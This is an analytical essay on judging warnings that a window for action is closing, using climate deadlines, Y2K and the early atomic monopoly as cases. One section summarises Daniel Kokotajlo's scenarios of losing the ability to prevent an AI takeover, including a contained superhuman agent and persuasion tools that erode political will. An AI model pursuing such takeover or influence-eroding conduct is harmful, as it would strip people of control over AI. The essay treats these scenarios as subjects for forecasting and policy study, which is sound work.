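# The track record of claims that a window for action was closing

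## What it means to say that a window for action is closing

People who warn of a danger often add that there is limited time to prevent it. A closing-window claim is a claim that a particular action will prevent a particular harm only if someone takes it before some date or event. Scientists, officials and campaigners have made such claims about nuclear weapons, the ozone layer, climate change and epidemics, and now make them about the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). But "time is running out" can mean several different things, and nobody can judge whether a warning proved right without knowing which one the speaker meant.

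Climate research offers an unusually complete example. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) calculated that 2035 was the latest year in which the world could begin a moderate switch to renewable energy and still have a two-in-three chance of keeping global warming below 2°C in 2100.

Six questions take this claim apart, and they work on any other.

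In the paper, those who must act are "policy makers", which in a calculation about world emissions has to mean most of the large governments together. To prevent warming of more than 2°C in 2100, measured against the average for 1861–1880, they must start by 2035 to raise the share of renewables in world energy by two percentage points a year, from a starting level of 14 percent. The paper calls this pace moderate, but the share had grown by less than half a point in the whole decade before 2015, and even at the moderate pace the full switch takes 43 years.

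The fifth question is how the chance disappears. Here, part of the carbon dioxide from each year of delay stays in the air for centuries, so a later start means a larger total. The chance can partly come back if technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air work on a large scale later in the century, in which case the date moves from 2035 to 2042.

### The chance of success over time

Let S(t) be the probability of preventing the harm if action starts at time t. With the actor, the action and the harm held fixed, the argument about a deadline is an argument about the shape of S. The value of meeting a deadline T, instead of acting k years later, is

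S(T) − S(T + k).

This difference can be large, or so small that the deadline hardly matters. It can also be negative if waiting brings better tools or knowledge.

Suppose a river will crest at midnight and a town needs six hours to stack sandbags. Crews who start at any time up to 6 p.m. keep the water out nine times in ten, but crews who start at 7 p.m. succeed only one time in ten. Starting at 6 p.m. instead of 7 p.m. therefore raises the probability of success, S, by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while starting at 3 p.m. instead of 6 p.m. doesn't raise it at all. 6 p.m. is a hard deadline because S is flat before it and drops sharply after it.

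The climate example looks quite different. For the moderate switch and the 2°C target, Aengenheyster and colleagues' results give roughly these values of S:

| Year in which the switch starts | Chance of staying below 2°C in 2100 |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 95% |
| 2026 | 90% |
| 2035 | 67% |
| 2040 | 47% |

Starting in 2035 instead of 2040 raises the probability from 0.47 to 0.67, or about four percentage points for each year. Between 2026 and 2035, each year of delay lowers it by about two and a half points. The yearly loss therefore grows over time, but nothing in particular happens in 2035. That is only the year when the probability falls to two-thirds, the paper's chosen cutoff. On the same curve, requiring a 90 percent chance gives 2026, and accepting a roughly even chance gives 2040. A gradual loss like this can be as serious as a hard deadline, but it doesn't justify saying that action is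 worth taking in December and pointless in January.

S can also recover. Suppose legislators who want to pass a safety law have a 60 percent chance of preventing the harm if they bring their bill forward this year. Their chance falls to 10 percent next year, after they lose an election, but rises to 50 percent four years from now, after another election. Waiting one year would therefore lower their chance by 50 percentage points, while waiting four years would lower it by only 10. The 50 percent figure assumes that the harm won't have arrived by then, and it should be lower if the harm might. A claim about a window that can reopen needs a value of k, because advice to act now or never is very different from advice to act now or in four years.

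Spaceflight has the clearest examples. Launch opportunities for Mars come about every 780 days, according to doc.surf's *Launch window*, while the alignment that let Voyager 2 visit four outer planets occurs once in 175 years. Some windows never reopen on a timescale that matters to the people deciding. A melted Greenland or West Antarctic ice sheet would not grow back even if temperatures returned to their preindustrial level, as the Helmholtz Climate Initiative's *Tipping points* explains.

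### Four dates that people mistake for one another

"We have until 2040 to save the ice sheet" is the sort of sentence that appears in headlines. It could be a short version of any of these four invented statements:

- If emissions have not fallen by 2040, the ice sheet will melt whatever anyone does afterwards.
- If emissions have not fallen by 2040, the world will miss its 2°C target.
- The ice sheet will start to break up in 2040.
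- The coalition that supports a climate law will lose office in 2040.

The first of these describes a point of no return, after which the action can no longer prevent the harm, no matter how much anyone spends. In terms of S, the probability has fallen to about zero and stays there for every version of the action that people could actually carry out. Crossing a dangerous threshold is not enough to meet this standard. *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008) distinguishes the two by defining a "tipping level" as the amount of climate forcing (the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the planet's energy balance) that will bring about a particular consequence if it lasts long enough. The point of no return comes when the consequence has become inevitable even if the forcing goes down again. Because oceans and ice sheets respond slowly, the world can exceed the tipping level for a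 while and still avoid the consequence if the forcing drops back in time. The paper adds that points of no return are inherently hard to define because the dynamics are nonlinear.

In a weaker sense, a window closes when a target expires, meaning that people can no longer meet a chosen goal, although action still reduces the harm. In the 2018 calculations, starting the moderate switch in 2040 gives a 2 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C, so for practical purposes that goal has expired. The same policy still gives a 47 percent chance of staying below 2°C. Someone who took "too late for 1.5" to mean "too late to act" would give up that chance. Aengenheyster and colleagues' paper is about target expiry at a chosen level of confidence, although its title refers to a "point of no return." That point depends on how much effort people are willing to make. It is 2035 at two points a year, 2045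 at five, and 2051 if the world could stop all emissions overnight.

The statement about the coalition describes a political opportunity, which political scientists call a policy window, after John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach the agenda of the US government. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes Kingdon's three streams, which run more or less independently: attention to problems, the slow development of solutions, and politics, meaning whether the people in power have the motive and the opportunity to act. A major change in policy needs all three to meet, but they meet only briefly, and most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention can shift to a new problem within days, while a workable solution takes years of drafting and softening before experts and officials will accept it. Advocates therefore prepare their solutions in advance and wait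 for a suitable problem.

Policy windows often close for mundane reasons. Commons Library, in a summary of Kingdon for campaigners, lists a crisis that passes, a change of key personnel, a problem that seems to have gone away, and a failure to settle on one proposal. None of these makes the harm harder to prevent. Suppose the 60 percent for the legislators with the safety bill combines a 75 percent chance that the bill passes with an 80 percent chance that the law then works. After the election, the chance of passage drops to 12.5 percent, which gives them their 10 percent, but the law would work as well as before. The window has nearly closed for the legislators, whose action is to bring the bill forward, but nothing has changed for the legislature, whose action is to pass it. Much confusion about deadlines comes from speakers not saying which of these actors they mean.

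Policy windows also reopen, which is why Kingdon compared them to launch windows, according to a passage quoted in Marc Hudson's *Policy Windows*. It is hard to forecast when they will reopen, and scholars' loose use of the term has not made it easier. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, cites a review of the field which concluded that researchers used Kingdon's terms without agreeing on their definitions.

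The statement that the ice sheet will start to break up in 2040 is a threat-arrival forecast, which gives a date for the danger but not yet a deadline for action. Setting the deadline requires a second estimate, of how long the action takes to work. If a river will crest at midnight and sandbagging takes six hours, the work has to start by 6 p.m. People who treat the arrival date as the deadline will reliably start too late.

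### Kokotajlo's point of no return

*The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, an essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, is about the same gap between an event and the last chance to prevent it. He wrote it for people who planned their careers around forecasts of when AI systems might seize political control of the world. Kokotajlo argued that they should plan instead around the day when people working on the problem "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk", which could come years before any takeover.

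Kokotajlo gave three examples. In the first, a developer has safely contained a superhuman AI agent, but nobody knows how to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intend, and rivals who do not believe in the danger are about to build and release their own. In the second, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy, their abilities are improving much faster than methods for making them safe, and so much money depends on them that slowing down is politically hopeless. In the third, AI is not very capable except at persuasion, and persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

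The final harm has not occurred in any of these stories, and Kokotajlo's definition does not require it. The definition is looser than the strict one because it requires only a large fall in influence, while a strict point of no return requires S to reach about zero. The second and third examples are also policy windows that Kokotajlo expects to stay shut. That expectation needs a separate argument, since political will often returns.

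A commenter on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* raised a more basic objection, that a point of no return exists only relative to some set of possible interventions. The commenter's example was a net catching a falling ball. A one-kilogram ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second. A net that can absorb 19.6 units will stop the ball during the first two seconds of its fall, and a net twice as strong will stop it during the first four. The question of when it becomes too late to catch the ball has no answer unless the net is specified. Nobody can use the deadline to decide how strong a net to buy, because the deadline depends on the net's strength.

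Kokotajlo agreed, and pointed out that the essay had tied the point of no return to a "we" with a certain amount of influence to lose. The reply is fair, because a claim that names its actor and its action avoids the problem. The climate dates of 2035, 2045 and 2051 work the same way as the nets. But naming the actor does not answer the commenter's other doubt, which was that influence over something as complicated as the development of AI is probably lost in many small steps, some of them decades old, and that there may be no identifiable day on which most of it goes. Kokotajlo had allowed for a gradual loss in a short paragraph near the end, whereas the commenter thought that the loss really was gradual and that a single date was a rough approximation to it. They disagree about whether S falls suddenly or gradually, and the essay's examples cannot settle this because they are scenarios,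 not measurements.

Kokotajlo also co-wrote a prominent threat-arrival forecast, the scenario *AI 2027*, which named 2027 as the most likely year for AI to achieve "fully autonomous coding". He and his co-authors later moved the date back, as the Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The delay gives governments the same number of extra years to act only if whatever is closing the window has slowed down too. If the obstacle is the money that depends on AI, as in Kokotajlo's second example, a later arrival date could leave the deadline unchanged.

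### Five verdicts

Once a deadline has passed, there are five possible findings about the claim behind it. A warning that the town by the river had to begin sandbagging by 6 p.m. can illustrate all five.

| Verdict | What the evidence has to show | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Held | The chance disappeared at about the stated time | Streets where crews started by 6 p.m. stayed dry; streets where they started at 7 flooded |
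| Misdated | The chance did disappear, but clearly earlier or later than stated | Only streets where crews started by 3 p.m. stayed dry |
| Did not close | Nobody met the deadline, and either later action still worked or the harm never came | Crews started at 9 p.m. and kept the water out |
| Averted | People acted in time, and the harm would have followed if they had not | Crews started at 5 p.m., and the river stood half a meter above the street, against the bags |
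| Not scorable | The claim lacks a component, its outcome is still to come, or nothing shows what would have happened otherwise | Crews started at 5 p.m., the street stayed dry, and nobody measured the river |

A disaster after the deadline is not enough to rate a claim "held". If the streets that started sandbagging early also flooded, sandbags were never going to help, and there was no window to close. A rating of "did not close" may have to wait until long after the deadline, because the harm can come much later than the last chance to prevent it. The 2035 climate deadline, for example, concerns harm in 2100, so the absence of a catastrophe in 2036 would not refute it.

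In both of the last two rows of the table, people acted and the street stayed dry. The rows differ only in what people measured. A claim counts as "averted" only if there is evidence from outside the warning itself, such as a measurement of the danger, a similar place that did not act, or a model that has made other predictions correctly. Without such evidence, even a self-defeating warning, one that prompts the action that keeps it from coming true, has to stay among the claims that nobody can score.

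Other claims can't be checked because they never had a date. The Heritage Foundation's *AI*, a commentary for an international summit in New Delhi, argues that states can still steer AI if they act before the systems become too autonomous to govern. This may well be true, but the commentary gives no measure of "too autonomous", so no later observer could tell whether that point had come. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, acknowledges that it may be impossible to know when governments reach the point of no return for restraining AI, and takes this as a reason to act early. That is reasonable advice, but the same uncertainty would always let a government that waited reply that the point still lay ahead.

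Aengenheyster and colleagues' claim has all six components and a stated cutoff, but it can't be scored yet either. It concerns the temperature in 2100, and even then a single outcome can't confirm a probability of 67 percent. The only way to assess the claim sooner is to test its parts, such as whether emissions without new policy grow by the assumed 1 percent a year and whether temperatures respond to them as the model predicts.

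## Why past warnings are hard to score

The hardest past warnings to check are the ones people acted on, because if the predicted harm didn't happen, it may be unclear whether their actions prevented it.

### Four possible outcomes

People either act on a warning or ignore it, and the harm either comes or doesn't.

| | No harm followed | Harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| People acted | The action worked, or there was never any danger | The danger was real, but the action was too late, too weak or useless |
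| Nobody acted | The warning was probably wrong, at least about the date | The danger was real, but acting in time may or may not have prevented it |

A warning counts heavily against the person who gave it only if people ignored it and the harm has not occurred, even though there has been enough time for it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the combinations differ. Suppose that, before anyone knows the outcome, a deadline has a 30 percent chance of being real, meaning that the harm will probably come if people miss it and probably won't if they meet it. If the deadline is real and people act in time, let the chance of no harm be 80 percent, since even timely action can fail. If the deadline isn't real, let the chance of no harm be 98 percent, which leaves a little room for the same harm to arise in some other way. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability after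 new evidence, then gives the chance that the deadline was real, given that people acted and no harm followed:

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.98) = 0.240 / 0.926 ≈ 0.26

The quiet outcome has barely moved the estimate, from 30 percent to 26. Now suppose that nobody acted, so that the chance of escaping harm from a real deadline is only 10 percent:

(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.98) = 0.030 / 0.716 ≈ 0.04

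Nothing happened in either case, but in the second the warning was almost certainly wrong. If the action had been good enough to raise the chance of a quiet outcome from 80 percent to 98, that outcome would have left the estimate unchanged at 30 percent. When people prepare better, they learn less from a quiet outcome about whether they needed to prepare.

Arguments about old warnings go on for so long partly because, when people have acted and no harm has followed, neither side changes its view much. A believer who was 80 percent confident that the warning was right ends at 77 percent, and a skeptic who started at 5 percent ends at 4.

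A disaster that follows a determined effort to prevent it is weak evidence that there was ever a window, because it may be one that no action could have prevented. With the same numbers, and assuming that an unreal deadline means no danger, a disaster raises the probability that the deadline was real from 30 percent to 95 percent if nobody acted and to 81 percent if people did. Suppose instead that 10 of the 70 percentage points for an unreal deadline cover cases where the chance of harm is 90 percent whatever anyone does. The two figures then fall to 73 and 37 percent.

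### Warnings that defeat themselves

The American sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a sound bank that fails because a rumor of its insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. In a footnote, Merton named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", which doesn't come true because it changes how people behave. Later writers usually call this a self-defeating prophecy. Neither kind occurs in astronomy, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit.

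Merton pointed out that whoever predicted the bank's collapse would cite the collapse as proof of having been right all along. When a warning is self-defeating, critics are likely to make the corresponding mistake and cite the absence of harm as proof that there was no danger. This is usually called the preparedness paradox, in which good preparation keeps the damage small and so makes itself look unnecessary.

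A warning can look wrong because it prompted action that prevented the disaster. But this is also a convenient excuse for anyone whose predicted disaster failed to arrive, so calling a disaster "averted" requires outside evidence of the danger.

### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is a good test because nobody could dispute the date. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s, experts feared failures in payrolls, banks and "embedded chips", small processors inside power stations, elevators and other equipment.

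Y2K computer failures were expected at midnight on December 31, 1999, but work to prevent them had to start earlier. In the US Department of State interview *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's preparations, said that federal agencies had begun coordinated repairs in 1995 and were still hard at work in mid-1999. He thought the big banks would never have finished if everybody had waited until early 1999 to start.

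When 2000 arrived, hundreds of things went wrong, but none caused serious disruption. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists American faults including late Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies and a degraded spy satellite. Koskinen estimated that the world had spent perhaps $200 billion on preparations, and other estimates ran as high as $500 billion. Thomas (2017), who had led Deloitte's international Y2K services, recalled a growing feeling afterwards that the problem had been a myth or a scam.

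The obvious way to test a warning is to compare those who spent a lot on preparing with those who spent little. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a UN-backed body funded by the World Bank, published an index of spending in 50 countries, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each. The index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, but the center saw no significant differences in outcomes.

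*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) describes Italy as the favorite example of poor preparation for Y2K. The country was rich and heavily computerized, but its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travelers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the New Year, but the country had no visible trouble.

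Small American firms had much the same experience. *The challenge of Y2K*, in The Christian Science Monitor, cited an October 1999 survey which found that more than half of those with some exposure to the problem, as many as 1.5 million employers, planned to ignore it. *Most small businesses win their Y2K gamble* (Hoover, 2000) reported that neither the government's small-business agency nor the largest small-business association received any panicked calls on the first working day of January 2000.

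Quiggin, an Australian economist who had published skeptical articles about Y2K before the date, concluded that most of the money was wasted. Quiggin argued that, except for a few critical systems that had to run without interruption, organizations should have waited for faults to appear and then repaired them, an approach called "fix on failure". Quiggin also thought the evidence for this was available by mid-1999. Many organizations, some of them badly prepared, had already entered their 2000 financial year without a single reported failure of a critical system. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of all failures would come during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. By that ratio, zero failures in 1999 implied zero in 2000. In surveys before the date, over 70 percent of companies said they had already had Y2K faults of some kind, and the public had noticed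 almost none of them.

The people who ran the repair programs explained the same comparison differently. In their account the late starters did well because the early starters had done the difficult part:

- In 1996 it cost $1 to $2 to repair a line of business software, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Automated tools instead brought it down to a few cents, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center.
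- Early testing also showed what people could leave alone. Koskinen's favorite example was elevators, which engineers tested for about a year before concluding that they didn't have a problem.
- Multinational companies repaired their suppliers' systems along with their own. When Italy's new Y2K coordinator began checking with the main utilities, they answered "It's been fixed", according to Umpleby (2017), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*.
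- In Russia and Ukraine, where automatic controls at fossil-fuel power plants had Y2K faults, operators ran the plants by hand, and American and European organizations helped to repair essential equipment.

On this account, Italy counts as a place that acted, even though its government did little, so its quiet New Year isn't evidence of what would have happened if no one had made Y2K repairs.

Quiggin had two replies. If safety really depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices, as the standard warnings claimed, late starters couldn't have relied on work done elsewhere. And if they could, Australia should have done the same. The first reply is a good argument against the original warnings, which did exaggerate how many devices were at risk. The second may be right about Australia, but it can't be right about every country at once, because someone had to do the work that the others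 relied on.

Umpleby reported another common defense of the spending, that so many knowledgeable executives wouldn't have paid for repairs without a real problem. Quiggin's account of their incentives weakens this defense. Managers who skipped the repairs gained little if nothing went wrong and risked blame or a lawsuit if something did, while those who repaired everything could always credit the repairs if January was uneventful. Koskinen described the same pressure: an executive whose systems had failed could hardly say, "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right." People under such pressure will spend heavily whether the danger is small or large.

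The comparison also rests on poor data about who had prepared and what went wrong. In *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, admitted that Pentagon analysts had overestimated the risk in many countries, perhaps because they assumed other countries did business like the United States. The Senate Special Committee counted 32 countries, including Germany and Britain, that reported no incidents to the international center even though reliable news services had found many. In Scientific American's *The Glitch That Didn't Steal New Year's*, a finance worker described continuing faults at banks and investment firms, some serious, and said there was almost no chance they would be reported publicly, partly because companies feared lawsuits.

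Inspections of the machines are better evidence than comparisons between countries. The British Ministry of Defence found that 35 percent of its vulnerable systems needed fixing and 18 percent needed major work, according to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000). Los Angeles County estimated that about 60 percent of its computerized systems would have stopped, including those that paid staff and benefit claimants. Both organizations had spending to justify, and a system that needed fixing might only have printed the wrong date. Inspections of embedded chips, though, supported the skeptics. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 percent of the chips would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 found a rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower.

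The Y2K warnings therefore have to be scored separately for different kinds of systems. For large payroll, banking and benefit systems, repairs probably averted the danger. Engineers found the faults beforehand, the repairs took years, and even Quiggin would not have left the most critical systems until they failed. Most small firms that missed the deadline came through anyway, so the window did not close for them, although some may have benefited from free repairs that software companies supplied. It did not close for embedded chips either, since nearly all of them would have kept working without repair. When Quiggin wrote in 2005, nobody had seriously evaluated how much of the money had gone to the systems that needed it.

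### Lists of failed warnings

People who doubt a new warning often list past warnings that ended without harm. If people acted on every one of 100 warnings with the numbers from the Bayesian example, about 93 would end without harm. A critic could list all 93 as failures, even though 24 of them described a real danger that people then prevented.

Real lists of past warnings are far from complete. Opponents usually compile them, and they choose the most extreme claims. People remember the Y2K predictions about the end of civilization. But from September 1999 onward, the International Y2K Cooperation Center published three reports that predicted few serious disruptions, if any. These forecasts were correct but dull. Umpleby wrote that when reporters were asked why they hadn't publicized the progress of the repairs, the answer was "Good news is no news." Forecasts like these rarely reach a list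 of failures or successes, because nobody remembers them. Even a systematic collection, such as one count of 79 climate predictions, can include only what somebody thought worth recording.

Lists of failed warnings leave out vague ones, because a warning that says only that time is running out can't be proved wrong. The people on these lists are mostly those who made a claim precise enough to check, such as naming a year, and the lists can make them look less reliable than people who never committed themselves. Lists of successful warnings tend to include too many vague ones, because a sufficiently vague warning will fit some later event.

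Other warnings are hard to score because they described what would happen without action. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might acquire nuclear weapons. According to *Thinking about the Next Arms Race* (2020), a lecture on nuclear policy, speakers who cite this warning usually add that it didn't come true. The lecturer considers this unfair because Kennedy was describing what would happen unless governments acted, and they then negotiated a test ban and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

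The lecturer had written a book of such warnings, and described the aim as painting "as black a picture as I could" so that people would prevent what it showed. If that defense means a warning can't be counted as wrong when the worst fails to happen, the warning shouldn't be used as evidence of how likely the worst was either. Critics can still fairly ask what the speaker expected if nobody acted, and whether there was good reason to expect it.

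### Three ways to find out what would have happened

To score a warning that people heeded, an investigator has to estimate what would have happened if they had acted differently. There are three main ways to do this, and each can mislead.

Simulation means building a model of the danger and running it without the action, as atmospheric scientists have done for a world without the ozone treaty. A model that shares the warning's assumptions will tend to agree with it, so their agreement is weak evidence unless the model has also correctly predicted things that people could check. Y2K engineers could test more directly by setting a test machine's clock forward and watching what happened. This showed whether that machine would fail, but not whether failures would spread from company to company or how quickly staff would switch to working by hand. The worst Y2K forecasts depended on both.

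Investigators can also compare places that acted at different times, but the comparison can mislead because people in the greatest danger often act first. The countries that depended most on computers, for example, started their Y2K repairs early. Similarly, residents of the lowest street in a river town might put out sandbags before their neighbors do. If every street stays dry, the early work looks pointless, although the lowest street would have flooded without it. What people do on one street can also change what happens on another. Crews who finish early may lend spare sandbags to a street that started late, which makes the delay look harmless. Their wall may also push water into the next street, which makes sandbags look more effective than they are.

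Archives help most when the danger lay in someone else's secret plans or weapons, as Soviet archives do with Cold War warnings. They may take decades to open, and the governments that hold them choose what to release. Even a full record of what leaders planned can't show what they would have done in a crisis that never came. Someone also has to write things down and keep them. The US Senate's Y2K committee disbanded on February 29, 2000, and the international Y2K center was due to close the next day. Australia had spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars on Y2K, but its official report ran to 17 pages and did not weigh the benefits against the cost.

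## The American atomic monopoly and the Soviet missile threat

A chance to act can disappear because a rival catches up. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and many people thought it had to act before this monopoly ended, either to bring the technology under international control or to stop the Soviet Union by force. From the late 1950s, people feared that Soviet missiles would soon outclass American ones. Papers that both governments kept secret for decades now show when the Soviets caught up.

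### The case for acting before the monopoly ended

In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, sent the government a secret report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years. Soviet scientists had understood the basic physics in 1940, so secrecy would not hold them back for long. The United States could not count on a uranium shortage to stop them either. Nobody knew how much uranium the Soviets had, but it would be rash to assume that a country with a fifth of the world's land had no large deposits. American industry could always build more bombs, but a bigger stockpile would not protect crowded cities from a surprise attack. Apart from scattering the cities, the only protection the scientists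 could see was an international agreement with strict controls.

The Franck Report gave a political deadline, followed by a technical one. It expected an arms race to start "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb. It warned that making that demonstration an unannounced attack on Japan might destroy the trust needed for an agreement on international control of nuclear weapons. It proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island instead, in front of representatives of the United Nations. For the technical deadline, it estimated that after the first demonstration other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level.

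The US government dropped the bomb on two Japanese cities, but it did take up the idea of international control. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* for the State Department in March 1946. They assumed the American monopoly would end, and expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. They warned that the United States might even end up worse off than its rivals, because a democracy reluctant to strike first is at a disadvantage with a weapon that favors surprise.

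The consultants did not believe inspectors could police bomb-making plants owned by national governments. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the consultants wanted a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. It would spread these plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its soil would thereby warn the others, which would still have plants on theirs. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end of a long series of steps.

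### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. On June 14, 1946, Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", meaning the living and the dead, as Williams (2005) recounts. Baruch had changed the consultants' plan in several ways:

- No country could use its Security Council veto on atomic matters.
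- Violators would face swift punishment, which could include atomic attack.
- The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable.
- Private companies, not the Authority, would do most of the mining and refining.

Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviets had only two advantages in the negotiations, American ignorance of their progress and of their uranium. He said Baruch was asking them to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue.

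Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. The United States would destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, the veto would remain, and each country would punish its own violators. Each side wanted the other to take the greater risk first. In December, ten members of the United Nations atomic commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and their abstentions in practice ended its chances.

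### When the Soviet bomb arrived

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had told the secretary of war in 1944 that the Soviets could build a bomb in three or four years, according to the US Department of Energy's OSTI. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, told Congress that the Soviets would need twenty years, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010). In 1948 Groves wrote that the Soviets would have needed at least ten years even if the Americans had sent them complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered.

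| Forecaster and date of forecast | First Soviet bomb | Compared with August 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | Three or four years away | One to two years early |
| Franck and colleagues, June 1945 | Three or four years after the first demonstration | About right |
| US intelligence, October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | Four months to four years late |
| Groves, June 1948 | 1955 or later, even with blueprints | At least six years late |
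| CIA, July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 | Almost four years late |

Groves had asked the industrialists who built the American plants how long the Soviets would take to build their own. According to War on the Rocks, one of them, Rafferty, thought the Soviets would need five years to develop the barrier, a very fine filter for separating uranium isotopes, and ten to build the plant that used it. But the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which is made in reactors, so it didn't depend on that plant.

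The CIA's estimate was wrong because its analysts misjudged the Soviet uranium supply. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), they relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviets had little good ore. In 1947 an informant at a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that the works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium of that purity was extracting uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium. The analysts decided that the Soviets could not have the ore for this and kept their estimate, but the Soviets were already mining usable ore in the Urals. Franck's group had reasoned better about uranium in 1945 without any secret intelligence.

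In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date for a Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. Its analysts repeated the mid-1953 date on August 24, 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, and again on September 20, three weeks after it (Burr 2009). The CIA's director then told Congress that the error was only "a few months". That was true of the earliest date, but the most probable date was off by nearly four years. Scoring a forecast like this requires deciding beforehand which date counts.

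In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin judges that scientists, generals and politicians all failed to predict the Soviet bomb accurately. Franck and colleagues look like an exception, although with guesses ranging from the late 1940s to 1970, somebody was bound to come close. They also had some luck. Burr reports that spying saved the Soviets a year or two, so without it the test might have come in 1950 or 1951, slightly later than Franck's group expected. Still, their reasons for thinking the monopoly would be short were good.

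### Whether an agreement was ever possible

Franck's group was right about the Soviet bomb but may have been wrong about the chance of an agreement. The group believed that every country would dread nuclear war, so only a lack of trust could prevent an agreement. Historians doubt that this was true of Stalin. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945, seems not to have feared an arms race, and opposed admitting foreign inspectors. Forty years later, Gromyko was still certain that Stalin would never have given up the project.

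Many American officials did not want an agreement much either. They thought the bomb gave them power over the Soviets and that the monopoly would last for many years. Estimates of a long monopoly, like Groves's, weakened the case for hurrying. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better estimates would have saved the negotiations. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb the Soviet Union, and any sequence of steps would have favored one side during the transition. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes.

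Zaidi and Dafoe think that only large changes might have made a difference, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945, much less conflict over Europe and Asia, or equal military strength on both sides. The last of these is a problem for the original argument, because if a bargain needed two equal sides, the American monopoly was an obstacle to agreement, and losing it made some kinds of agreement easier. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their missiles in 1972, although by then they were bargaining over the size of their arsenals, not whether to have them. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

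Franck and colleagues' claim about the technical date held, while Groves and the CIA misdated the end of the monopoly. The political claim was that governments could prevent an arms race by agreeing on international control before the Soviets had a bomb. An arms race followed, with fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. But international control was never put into effect, so the claim can't be scored. Most of the evidence suggests that the chance of agreement was already close to zero when Baruch spoke, in which case the world lost little by missing the 1949 deadline. Nobody can say whether the chance would have been higher if the Americans had first shown the bomb on a barren island.

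### The same deadline as an argument for war

Other people accepted the deadline but wanted a different action. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favored using force while the Soviets could not reply with atomic weapons. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring the Soviets to accept the Baruch Plan or have the United States drop atomic bombs on their atomic plants. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, though often a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war. He went further in one speech, according to a listener's memory quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe. Russell argued that once both countries had the bomb, they would sooner or later fight a war far worse than either world war. He said that only an American nuclear attack before then could prevent it, and that afterwards "it would be too late."

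It is doubtful that a preventive attack on the Soviet Union would have worked. The United States had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 a year later, and its planners did not know where many of the targets were. Zaidi and Dafoe think that a strike would probably have led to a general war in which millions of people died and the Soviets occupied much of Europe for at least a year. American voters were tired of war, and many officials saw no hurry because they expected the monopoly to last. Public support for a preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, when, by Russell's reasoning, it was already too late.

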